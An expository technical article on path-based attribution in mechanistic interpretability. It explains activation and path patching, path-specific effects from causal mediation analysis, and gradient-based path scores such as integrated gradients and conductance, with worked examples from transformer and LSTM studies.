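# Path-based attribution in mechanistic interpretability, and when chained effects show what makes a difference

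## Background: networks as graphs, and what it means for a part to make a difference

Mechanistic interpretability studies the internal computations of neural networks to explain their behaviour. Much of this work produces a diagram of a network's internal parts, with a chain of arrows running from the input to the output. Path-based attribution methods assign a number to such a chain, usually by multiplying or adding the effects of its links. A high number suggests that the parts on the chain made a difference, so that the network would have answered differently without them. Whether that interpretation is right depends on how researchers computed the number and on what "made a difference" means.

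### The transformer as a graph

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each holding an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Neither block overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the running total as a communication channel between layers, and the usual name for it is the residual stream. After n layers, the stream at one token position is

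r = e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + aₙ + mₙ

where e is the token's starting vector and aₖ and mₖ are the outputs of the attention block and the MLP in layer k. Because every block takes this sum as its input, the output of each component enters every later component directly, without having to pass through the layers in between.

The network is therefore a directed graph, with components as nodes and an edge from each component to every later one. No edge runs backwards within a single pass, so the graph has no loops. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, defines a circuit as a subgraph whose parts jointly contribute to a particular behaviour.

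An attention block consists of several heads that run in parallel, and each head adds its own output to the stream. Heads are the parts that move information between token positions. A head computes where to read separately from what to copy. It determines where to read by forming a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each position it can read from, taking their dot products, and converting these into positive weights that sum to one, called the attention pattern. A linear map turns the stream at each of those positions into a value vector, and the head adds the weighted average of the value vectors, after one more linear map, to the stream at the current position. If a researcher records the attention patterns and holds them fixed, as Elhage and colleagues do, the rest of the head's computation is linear, but the analysis leaves out any influence exerted by changing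 the pattern.

The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a longer vector, applies a non-linear function to each entry (a neuron), and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original size. Because of the non-linear step, the effect of two changes made together may not equal the sum of their separate effects.

A normalisation step rescales the stream before each block reads it. For a fixed input, this is close to multiplying by a constant, so Barez and colleagues leave it out of their equations. But the constant depends on the whole stream, so changing one component slightly alters the scale at which later blocks read all the others.

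After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A larger logit means a more probable next token. Researchers often track the difference between two logits. For the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", they would subtract the logit of "John" from that of "Mary". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust this measure most, partly because a component that promotes names in general raises both logits, so its effect cancels out. The difference is also nearly linear in the residual stream, so researchers can credit each component with a share of it. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, also recommend it and note that it can reveal components that work against the right answer. But it can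 mislead, because it also grows when an intervention only lowers the logit of the wrong name.

### Features

Single neurons make awkward nodes because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore work with features, which are directions or units that are active on few inputs and often have a describable meaning, such as "in an acronym". A sparse autoencoder learns features by rewriting an activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. A transcoder learns them by reproducing an MLP layer's output from its input, so its features can stand in for the layer's computation. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) link transcoder features into "attribution graphs".

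Barez and colleagues require a feature to be causally relevant to the concept it represents, whereas Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use "feature" to mean only a subspace of the network's representations and leave that subspace's meaning to further evidence. The second, weaker definition is safer here, because calling something a feature under the first already assumes part of what a path score should establish.

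### Changing a part and watching the output

Most causal methods in the field rest on the idea of counterfactual dependence, which Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces to the philosopher David Lewis. In Lewis's 1973 account, an event E depends on an event C if E would have occurred had C occurred, and would not have occurred had C not occurred. In a network, the output counterfactually depends on a component if changing the component to a specified other value would have changed the output.

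Ablation supplies the other value by setting the component's activation to zero, to its average over many texts, or to something else neutral. Patching takes the value from a run on another input. In Mueller's example the clean input is "The manager", which calls for "is", and the corrupted input is "The managers", which calls for "are". The researcher runs the corrupted input and stores one component's activation, then runs the clean input with the stored activation written over the component's own. Everything downstream recomputes. The resulting change in the logit difference is the component's total effect:

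total effect = Y(a) − Y(a′)

where Y is the output measure, a is the component's clean value and a′ the value written in.

The vocabulary varies between papers. In causal mediation analysis, the statistical framework behind much of this work, "total effect" usually means the effect of the input on the output. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) follows that usage and divides this effect into an indirect part that runs through a chosen component and a direct part that bypasses it. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) calls the indirect part by its standard name, the natural indirect effect, and identifies it as the quantity that patching computes. The result of a patching experiment can therefore be described as either the component's total effect on the output or the input's indirect effect through that component.

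We can only say whether the output depends on a component once we specify what the component would have been instead. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" picks out parts that handle the landmark. Patching in activations from an Italian version of the sentence picks out parts that register the language, and may miss the parts that recall the fact. The choice of ablation matters in the same way. If a feature's activation is 4 on every prompt, replacing it with its average has no effect, but setting it to zero may change the answer.

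Dependence also varies with context, meaning what the rest of the network is doing. Suppose a component C switches on only when both A and B are on, and that the clean input turns A and B on while the corrupted input turns them off. Switching A off in the clean run switches C off, but switching A on in the corrupted run has no effect because B is still off. If C instead needs only one of the two, switching A off in the clean run has no effect, but switching A on in the corrupted run switches C on. Heimersheim and Nanda use these two cases to show that patching corrupted values into a clean run is a different experiment from patching clean values into a corrupted run. The context also includes the parts downstream of the change. A total effect is measured with all of them free to respond, so a researcher who holds some of them at their original values may get a different answer.

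### Three questions behind one arrow

Suppose a diagram shows an arrow from part A to part B and another from B to the output. The arrows might mean that A and B are active on the same inputs, that A feeds into B so that changing A changes B, or that changing A would change the output. These are separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

Joshi and colleagues sort such claims with the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung covers whether A correlates with B, the middle rung whether changing A changes B, and the top rung whether changing A would have changed B for this particular input. Evidence for a claim on one rung is not enough to support a claim on the next. They warn that claims on the top rung remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. A narrow question about one component is easier to answer than that suggests, since a researcher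 can run a network twice on the same prompt, once with the component altered, and compare the outputs. It is still hard to say which concept the alteration changed, or whether the result holds for other prompts. The ladder also doesn't specify whether B is the next part in the chain or the final output, and what chained scores show depends on which it is.

A small example shows how correlation can mislead. An early attention head writes an amount h into the residual stream, and two later features read it. Feature A equals 2h, and feature B, one layer later, equals 3h. Only B feeds the output, and the logit difference is 1 + B.

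| Run | Head h | Feature A | Feature B | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Prompt 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Prompt 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Prompt 4 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Prompt 3, A set to 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 7 |
| Prompt 3, B set to 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Prompt 3, head set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The head is a common cause of features A and B, and B is always 1.5 times A across the four unaltered prompts. An arrow of strength 1.5 from A to B would therefore predict B without error on these prompts, but it would wrongly imply that removing A on prompt 3 takes B from 6 to 0 and the logit difference from 7 to 1. Removing A actually leaves B and the logit difference unchanged, and removing B leaves A unchanged. Observing more prompts without intervening would not reveal that the head causes both features.

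Trained models show a similar gap between activity and effect. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared two tasks in the language model GPT-2 Medium: completing sentences like the one about John and Mary, and naming the colour of an object from a list. In the names task, "inhibition heads" steer later "mover heads" away from the repeated name, and the mover heads copy the other name. The inhibition heads are also active in the colour task and attend to plausible words, so their activity alone would suggest that they help. Yet replacing their signal to the mover heads improved the logit difference by about 1 to 3 per cent.

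A part can also feed the next part without making a difference to the output. Mueller argues that even when each step in a chain depends on the one before it, the last step often does not depend on the first.

### Why score paths at all

A total effect measures how much a part changes the output, but it doesn't show the route by which the change happens. In the table, setting the head to zero on prompt 3 lowers the logit difference by 6. The drop would also be 6 if the head wrote straight to the output and feature B did not exist.

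Heimersheim and Nanda describe two structures that a researcher cannot tell apart by patching one component at a time. In one, A affects the output through B. In the other, A affects the output directly, while B reads A and boosts or dampens the signal. To distinguish them, the researcher has to measure a path-specific effect by passing a change along one route and withholding it from the others.

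Knowing the route can also help researchers predict the effect of an intervention. Merullo and colleagues traced the colour task backwards from the logit difference and found heads that pass information about the question to the mover heads, where it helps determine which colour word they read. If so, cutting off the information these heads collect should reduce the model to choosing at random among the three colours on offer. When the researchers blocked these heads' attention from the final position to the relevant words of the question, accuracy fell from 49.6 to 35 per cent, close to one in three. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads left accuracy at about 49.9 per cent.

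Routes, however, are extremely numerous. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, counted them for image classifiers that also add each block's output to a running sum. At every block a path either goes through or skips past, so n blocks give 2ⁿ paths, and each new block doubles the number. With two blocks the output is

y₂ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀))

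and if f₂ is linear the last term splits in two, which gives four terms for four paths. If f₂ is not linear the term does not split, and the paths have no separate contributions to add up until someone linearises the block or chooses some other convention.

The path count alone is a poor measure of importance. Deleting one block removes half of all paths, but Veit and colleagues found that most such deletions made no noticeable difference to the performance of a 110-layer classifier.

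*Attention is Not All You Need* (2021) extends this picture to transformers, describing them as an interdependent ensemble of paths of different lengths. GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers with 16 heads each. In each layer, a path can go through one of the heads or skip attention, then go through the MLP or skip it. This gives 34 options per layer and more than 10³⁶ paths in total, even without distinguishing token positions or individual features. There are too many to patch one by one, so researchers either test a few chosen paths or use derivatives and weights to compute scores for many paths at once.

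## Measuring one path by intervention

The exact definition of a path-specific effect comes from causal mediation analysis, and researchers have since adapted it to language models.

### Direct, indirect and path-specific effects

In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, originally 2001), Pearl illustrates the definitions with sex discrimination in hiring. An applicant's sex may affect the decision both directly and through qualifications, which are the mediator. The direct effect is how much the hiring of men would change if employers treated their applications as though they came from women. The indirect effect is how much it would change if men had women's qualifications but employers still treated them as men.

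Let x be the original value of the cause, x′ the new value, and M(x) the value that the mediator takes when the cause is x. Then

direct effect = Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x))

indirect effect = Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x))

Both formulas subtract the old output from the new one, so their sign is the reverse of the total effect defined earlier. Terms like Y(x, M(x′)) are nested counterfactuals because they take the value M(x′) from one hypothetical situation and use it in another. A researcher can isolate the direct effect by holding the mediator fixed, but the direct link has no intermediate variable to hold fixed, so isolating the indirect effect requires nesting.

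With several mediators, the same idea works edge by edge. Suppose that x feeds both A and B, that A feeds B, and that A and B both feed the output. To measure only the path from x through A and then B to the output, give A the new x. Give B the new value of A but the old x. Then give the output the new value of B but the old value of A. The path-specific effect is

Y(A(x), B(A(x′), x)) − Y(A(x), B(A(x), x))

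Edges on the chosen path carry the change, and all other edges keep the values they had before it. Pearl defines the effect for any set of edges this way, and describes the intervention as deactivating paths instead of fixing variables.

### Path patching on the names task

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) applied this method to GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. They studied indirect object identification, the names task that Merullo and colleagues later compared with the colour task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object of "gave". A simple procedure gives the right answer: find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

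The researchers generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these prompts, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3 per cent of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. For the corrupted input, they kept the template but used three unrelated names. The grammar stays the same, but no name repeats and no single answer stands out.

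Path patching measures how a sender (one attention head) affects the output through one or more receivers. A receiver is either the query, key or value input of a later head, or the final state of the residual stream. The method takes four runs:

1. Run the model on the corrupted input and store the activations.
2. Run it on the clean input and store the activations.
3. Run it on the clean input again, with the sender's output replaced by its corrupted value and every other head frozen at its clean output. Let the MLPs and normalisation steps recompute, and record what each receiver would now get.
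4. Run it on the clean input once more, with the sender back to normal. Write the recorded values into the receivers, let everything after them recompute, and compare the logit difference with the original one.

Freezing the other heads in run 3 blocks every route from sender to receiver that passes through another head. It leaves open the direct route along the residual stream and all the routes through the MLPs in between. The score therefore covers every path that goes from the sender to the receiver without passing through another head, and then to the output by any route, since run 4 doesn't restrict where the receiver's altered output can go. If the receiver is the final residual stream, the score is the sender's direct effect on the logits, where "direct" includes the routes through MLPs.

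Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards, averaging each score over more than 200 pairs of inputs. With the final residual stream as receiver, patching three late heads, called mover heads, sharply reduced the logit difference. Patching two other heads raised it, so those heads normally reduce the model's preference for the right answer. The researchers then used the mover heads' queries as the receiver and found that four inhibition heads had the largest effects. Patching all four connections together moved the mover heads' attention towards the first "John". One step further back, the values of the inhibition heads depended on four heads that act at the second "John" and signal that the name has appeared before. The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven groups, including a group of backup heads that take over if the mover heads are removed.

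Each of these scores is a change in the model's final output. A large drop shows that the output depends on what the sender passes to the receiver when everything else the sender feeds is left alone, but not that it depends on the sender as a whole. Two of the heads that detect the repeated name act on the inhibition heads through both values and keys, and Wang and colleagues report that the two effects are opposite. Such a head can have a large effect along each route but a total effect smaller than either.

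### Giving each path its own input

Wang and colleagues tested one sender at a time. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths from input to output. Their construction is easiest to see on the two-block network from the background section, y₂ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)), where the input y₀ occurs once for each of the four paths. Give every occurrence a separate name:

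y₂ = u₁ + f₁(u₂) + f₂(u₃ + f₁(u₄))

If all four are equal, this is the original network. If only u₄ comes from another input, the only change is along the path through both blocks. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call the rewriting "Treeify" because it copies every shared part of the graph until each path has its own input. The researcher runs the expanded network and looks at the result, without having to split the non-linear term f₂ into separate contributions.

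A researcher can then test a hypothesis of the form "only these paths matter" by giving those paths the clean input and all other paths a different input. If the hypothesis is right, the output should stay the same. Any change in the output is Pearl's path-specific effect for the other paths.

The researchers tried this on induction, the behaviour by which a model that has read "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N" continues with "athan". In the standard explanation, a previous-token head in an early layer marks each position with the token that came before it. An induction head in a later layer then attends to a position marked with the current token and copies the token at that position. Their model was a two-layer transformer with eight heads per layer and no MLPs. It had one previous-token head and two induction heads.

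Their baseline hypothesis was that nothing passing through the two induction heads matters, so they gave all of those paths input from unrelated text. This changed the model's loss by an average of 0.702 per token, ignoring the direction of the change. The loss is a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the actual next token. They scored every other hypothesis against this baseline. A score of 0 per cent means the hypothesis did no better than the baseline, and 100 per cent means the loss was unchanged on every token.

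| Paths through the induction heads that keep the clean input | Share explained | Loss difference left |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0% | 0.70 |
| Only those in the standard explanation | 28.2% | 0.50 |
| The same tokens, also by way of other first-layer heads | 48.6% | 0.36 |
| A window of three recent tokens for finding the match | 55.2% | 0.31 |
| Also the identity of the token to be copied, for one head's key | 73.5% | 0.19 |

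The last column is 0.702 multiplied by the share left unexplained. The standard explanation describes a real mechanism, but it accounts for little more than a quarter of what the induction heads do in this model.

The final improvement came from looking at single tokens. In a news article that mentioned the "Newport Folk Festival" and then "Newport" again, the original model predicted "Folk", but the next word was "Jazz". The patched model was worse at induction and so did better on that word, but it did worse on repeated names such as "Newport". Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues inferred from this that one of the heads also applies a cruder rule, which raises the probability of any earlier word that tends to be repeated, whatever came before it. Adding the paths needed for that rule raised the score from 55.2 to 73.5 per cent.

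A high score here means that changing the paths off the list has little effect. Some paths on the list may still be unnecessary. The paper gives the example of an output set by a majority vote among identical parts. Any list that contains a majority of the parts gets a perfect score, so the researcher can't tell from the score whether the remaining parts also contribute to the vote.

### From a bundle of paths to a single one

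Many automated searches for circuits score edges. They replace what one component sends to another, let the rest of the network respond, and record the change in the output. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) point out in *IPE* that such a score mixes many paths together. The sender's activation already carries the influence of every path that leads into it, and the receiver passes its altered output on to every later component. If 10 paths lead into the sender and 10 lead out of the receiver, patching the edge between them tests 100 paths at once.

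IPE, short for Isolating Path Effects, passes a change along one path only. Take a path that starts at component a and goes through b and c to the output. Write f for what a component computes, x for its input in the clean run, and x′ for its input in the corrupted run. The changes are

Δa = f_a(x′_a) − f_a(x_a)

Δb = f_b(x_b + Δa) − f_b(x_b)

Δc = f_c(x_c + Δb) − f_c(x_c)

Removing the path instead of patching it means setting Δa to −f_a(x_a). The path's score is the difference in the output when the last change along the path is added to the clean residual stream just before the logits. Suppose that b's clean input is 3, of which a supplies 2, and that b outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 2, or 0 if it doesn't. In the clean run, b outputs 1. Removing a's contribution makes Δa −2, which reduces b's input to 1 and its output to 0, so Δb is −1. If c multiplies its input by three,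 Δc is −3. Any direct link from a to c doesn't affect the calculation, because c receives its clean input plus only Δb. The score is the path-specific effect for a single path, and computing it requires running only the components on the path.

There are still far too many paths to score them all, so IPE searches backwards from the output and extends a partial path only if its score so far is above a threshold. Brunello and colleagues assume that a longer path contributes at most as much as the part already found. This shortcut is reasonable, but it can fail when two strong signals cancel inside a component. The component then passes on very little, so the search stops there and never scores the two paths that lead into it.

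The researchers compared their results with the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand, leaving out the heads that work against the right answer. With a threshold of 10⁻⁴, IPE recovered 97.5 per cent of the circuit's nodes and 47.6 per cent of its edges. Both figures measure recall, the share of the known circuit that was found, and don't reflect how much else was found with it. The edge figure is more informative for a method meant to find paths. Lowering the threshold brings in more of the known circuit, but also more of the rest of the model, and the computation needed for the search grows exponentially. On a public benchmark, the version of IPE with corrupted inputs ranked near the top for GPT-2 small but did poorly on a larger model, Qwen-2.5.

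### Why path effects need not add up

The benchmark requires a score for each edge, so Brunello and colleagues added up the scores of all the paths that include that edge. This sum does not generally match the effect of patching the edge itself, because path effects are not additive.

The simplest case has one mediator, m = x, and an output y = x × m. The input x affects y along a direct path and an indirect path through m. The intervention changes x from 0 to 1.

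| Paths that carry the change | x as y receives it | m | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct path only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Path through m only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The total effect is 1, but each path alone has an effect of 0. Pearl gives the matching example of a patient who takes aspirin if and only if he receives a treatment, which works only with aspirin. Giving him either the treatment or the aspirin alone has no effect.

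When the same example is run the other way, from 1 to 0, changing either path alone lowers y from 1 to 0, so each path has an effect of −1. These effects sum to −2, while the total effect is −1. The direction of patching therefore determines whether both paths seem to matter or neither does. Direction also matters when patching single components.

The missing amount is an interaction, which we can compute by subtracting both path effects from the total:

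Y(x′, M(x′)) − Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x′)) + Y(x, M(x))

The interaction between the cause and the mediator is zero when the output is a weighted sum of the two. Many computations in transformers don't have this form. For example, an attention head multiplies an attention weight by a value, and one early component can affect both. If the component has to direct attention to a position and also supply the information read there, restoring only one of these signals may have no effect.

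Switching the paths one after another, and leaving each one switched, makes their effects add up exactly to the total effect, because each step begins where the last one ended. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) does this for a single mediator by measuring the direct effect first and then the indirect effect with the cause already at its new value. Le, Tu and colleagues (2026) write out the same scheme for two mediators and four paths in *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*. But each path's share depends on the order of switching. In the example above, whichever path is switched first gets 0 and the other gets 1, so the exact sum does not show which path the output depends on.

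### A mediator with two values at once

Path-specific effects can also require a mediator to take two different values in the same formula. In the earlier example with A and B, the formula uses both A(x) and A(x′) because A sends its new value to B and its old value to the output. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, call a mediator in this position a "recanting witness" because it sends different values along different paths, like a witness who changes their story. This happens whenever a mediator on a chosen path also feeds the output through a path that wasn't chosen.

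Their example concerns AZT, a harsh drug for AIDS. AZT can cause pneumonia, doctors treat pneumonia with antibiotics, and both the pneumonia and the antibiotics affect survival. Suppose we want to know how AZT would affect survival if antibiotic use stayed as it would have been without AZT. Then pneumonia has to affect survival as it would in a treated patient, but affect antibiotic use as it would in an untreated one. AZT also causes headaches, which lead patients to take painkillers. Blocking that route raises no such difficulty, because in this model headaches affect survival only through the painkillers.

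No experiment on patients can measure the first effect in general. Avin and colleagues prove this with two models that predict the same results in every possible experiment but have different path-specific effects. Their construction also applies to the drug. Suppose one third of untreated patients and two thirds of treated patients get pneumonia. AZT may cause it in one third of patients, while another third would get it either way and the rest never would. Or AZT may cause it in two thirds of patients and prevent it in the remaining third. A trial would show the same pneumonia rates in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers would have to observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

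Statisticians therefore often settle for a substitute, such as replacing the troublesome value with a random draw from the values that similar patients would have. Le and colleagues show that this gives the original effects exactly when the outcome is linear and the two mediators do not interact. In other cases the results can be badly wrong. In simulations across four scenarios, the substitute had the wrong sign in 5 to 43 per cent of cases and ranked the paths differently in 15 to 56 per cent.

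Neural networks avoid this problem because a researcher can rerun the same network on the same prompt, with and without a change. The researcher then knows both values of the mediator and can send each one where the definition requires it. In path patching, for example, an MLP between the sender and the receiver takes one value in run 3, where the sender is altered, and another in run 4, where it is not. Treeify's copies serve the same purpose. They have a counterpart in statistics, where *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) shows that nested counterfactuals become ordinary interventions in a suitably expanded graph.

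Patching one path creates a hybrid internal state, which may not arise on any real input. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe a component that learns to erase information by writing −x into a stream that already contains x, so a later component that reads the sum gets 0 on every input. If x is 5 in the clean run and 2 in the corrupted run, patching only the erasing path gives the later component 5 − 2 = 3, and patching only the other path gives it 2 − 5 = −3. Either patch may change the output a great deal, but the change reflects how the network handles a value that no prompt produces. Patching both paths together keeps the sum at 0, so the output doesn't change.

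A corrupted input that resembles the clean one makes such states less extreme. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on prompts that end just after the hyphen in a numerical range, and the model continued with a number 88.1 per cent of the time. Adding random noise to the input of all the attention heads cut this to 26.9 per cent. Feeding the heads a prompt with a different number left it at 88.1 per cent, so any remaining effect had to do with which number the model had read. A similar input does not rule out such states, though. In the erasing example, 5 and 2 are both ordinary values, and the trouble comes only from combining them.

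## Adding up products of derivatives over all paths

Path patching needs extra runs of the network for every path or set of paths, and the effects it measures may not add up to the total. Other methods take a derivative for each link, multiply the derivatives along each path, and add the products over paths. Their scores can cover every path at once. These scores equal the effects that patching would find if the network is linear, but in a nonlinear network they can add up exactly to the total and still be wrong about what would happen without a component.

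### Linear networks, where the path sum is exact

The geneticist Sewall Wright introduced path analysis in the 1920s to work out how variables influence one another through a diagram of arrows. Suppose every variable is a weighted sum of the variables that feed it, for example

m = 2x

y = 3m − 4x

Here x reaches y by two paths. The path through m has strength 2 × 3 = 6 and the direct path has strength −4, so the path sum is 2. When x is 5, m is 10 and y is also 10. Setting x to 0 lowers y by 10, which is 5 times the path sum. Each product also gives the exact effect of its own path. If only m receives the new x, y falls by 30, and if only the direct path receives it, y rises by 20.

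The same calculation works for a graph of any size. Put the weight from variable i to variable j in row i and column j of a matrix W. The entries of W² then add up the products over all two-edge paths, the entries of W³ do the same for three-edge paths, and so on. Because the graph has no loops, the powers eventually reach zero, and

I + W + W² + W³ + … = (I − W)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. In the example, the entry from x to y gets −4 from W and 6 from W². García-Puente, Spielvogel and Sullivant (2010), in *Identifying Causal Effects with Computer Algebra*, state the result for linear causal models, where the entries of this inverse are the total effects and each single product is a path-specific effect.

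If the direct weight were −6 instead of −4, the two products would cancel and the path sum would be 0. Changing x would then have no effect on y, even though x has a strong influence along each path. Adding the absolute values instead would give 12. So in a linear network, the signed path sum is non-zero exactly when changing the component would change the output.

The sum must include only paths that follow the arrows. Wright also used products of coefficients to account for correlations. *Generalized Instrumental Variables* (2013) describes how the sum for a correlation runs over all unblocked paths, including those that go back up to a common cause and down again. In the background section's table, such a path links features A and B through the shared attention head. But no directed path leads from A to B, so the path sum from A to B is 0.

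### What a nonlinearity changes

The total effect in a linear model is a derivative, and *Graphical Criteria for Efficient Total Effect Estimation via Adjustment* (2019) notes that this derivative does not depend on the value of x. In a nonlinear network it does. The chain rule still splits it into a sum over paths:

∂y/∂x = sum over paths of (∂m₁/∂x × ∂m₂/∂m₁ × … × ∂y/∂mₖ)

where m₁ to mₖ are the components along a path. Networks built from ReLUs show most clearly what the products contain. A ReLU is a neuron that passes on a positive input unchanged and otherwise outputs 0, so on a given input its slope is either 1 or 0. The product for a path is therefore the product of its weights if every neuron on it is switched on, and 0 if any of them is off. A path with an odd number of negative weights counts against the output. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) proves that the gradient of such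 a network is the difference between two non-negative totals, one for each sign.

This sum is exact only for an infinitesimal change, and removing a component is a large change. The usual shortcut multiplies the component's derivative by its activation, which assumes that the slope stays the same down to zero, so it can underestimate or overestimate the effect of removal. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the derivative is 0, so the shortcut gives x no credit, yet setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. The shortcut can overestimate the effect for the component from the last section that outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 2. With an input of 3, the derivative is 1 and the shortcut gives 3, but removing the input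 lowers the output only from 1 to 0.

Replacing each derivative with a ratio of finite differences does not solve the problem because, as Sundararajan and colleagues point out, the chain rule does not hold for such ratios in general. The product is correct along a single unbranched chain, where the intermediate differences cancel. But when paths interact, their separate effects can fail to sum to the total, as in the earlier example y = x × m.

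### Integrated gradients and neuron conductance

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, keeps the derivatives but takes them at many points. It starts from a baseline input x′, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the actual input x. Each input feature i gets the score

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where F is the network's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the average derivative along the line. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) the slope is 1 on the first half of the way from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half, so the average is ½ and the score is 2 × ½ = 1. For the component with a threshold of 2, the slope is 1 on the last third of the way to 3, and the score is again 1. Both now match the effect of removal.

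The scores also satisfy completeness, meaning they sum to F(x) − F(x′). On each small step along the line, the output changes by the sum of each input's derivative times that input's change, and adding up the steps gives the whole difference. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations are enough.

The straight line is one of many possible routes between the two endpoints. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that the total depends only on the endpoints, but each feature's share depends on the route. For the product of two inputs that both go from 0 to 1, the straight line gives each input ½, whereas moving one input after the other gives all the credit to the one moved second, as with path-specific effects. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single route that always treats interchangeable inputs alike.

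Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended the method to hidden neurons by applying the chain rule once, at the layer of interest. The conductance of a neuron h is the part of the integrated gradients that flows through it. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that it has a simpler equivalent form, which is cheaper to compute:

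conductance of h = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂h × dh/dα dα

At each step along the line, the researcher multiplies the output's sensitivity to the neuron by the change in the neuron's activation over that step. The conductances of all the neurons in a layer again sum to F(x) − F(x′).

Dhamdhere and colleagues compared these scores with ablation in an image classifier. For each of 100 images, they took the ten filters with the highest conductance, where a filter is a group of neurons that detect the same pattern at different positions. They removed each filter on its own and recorded the drop in the logit of the predicted label. Conductance correlated with these drops at 0.79. When they repeated the process with the shortcut, activation times gradient, the correlation was 0.92. They attributed the higher correlation to the test, because removing filters one at a time is much like taking a discrete gradient.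 But that is the right test for finding out what happens when a single filter is removed, and conductance, the complete score, did worse on it. Conductance was still informative about groups of filters, since removing an average of 3.7 of the 5,484 filters was enough to change the predicted label.

### Influence paths

The chain rule can split the integral at every link in a path, just as it can at one layer. *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models* (Lu, Mardziel and colleagues, 2020) does this for an LSTM, an older kind of language model that reads one word at a time and carries a memory, called the cell state, from each word to the next. The output is the difference between the model's scores for the correct and incorrect verb forms, such as "run" and "runs" after "The boys behind the tree". The baseline replaces the subject's vector with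 the midpoint between its singular and plural forms. Each path's influence is the product of the derivatives along it, averaged over the line from baseline to input.

In every type of sentence, the same path carried the most positive influence. It takes the subject's number into the second layer's cell state and keeps it there until the verb. When the verb immediately followed the subject, there were 16 paths, and this one carried 47 per cent of the total positive influence for singular subjects and 33 per cent for plural ones. When a phrase like "behind the tree" came between them, there were 6,946 paths, and its share fell to 10 per cent for singular subjects and 5 per cent for plural ones.

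To test the result, Lu and colleagues replaced parts of the model's computation with average values. In the sentences with an intervening phrase, the full model got the verb form right 87 per cent of the time. Averaging out the two units through which the main path enters the layers at the subject reduced this to 51 per cent, about chance. Doing the same at the intervening noun raised accuracy to 93 per cent, which fits the negative path sums for nouns like "tree" when the subject is plural. These results show that the output depends on the units, but they are weaker evidence about the main path alone, because averaging a unit cuts every path through it, including many that the researchers had scored separately.

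### Complete Path Contribution

Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, use a formula that is mathematically equivalent to influence paths. The contribution of a path is

C = ∫₀¹ (product of the derivatives along the path) × dxᵢ/dα dα

where xᵢ is the input at which the path starts. Their addition is to treat these scores as the smallest units of an accounting system. They define the contribution of any part of the network as the sum over all the paths that go through it. If someone sorts the paths into groups that do not overlap and leave none out, the group totals must sum to F(x) − F(x′).

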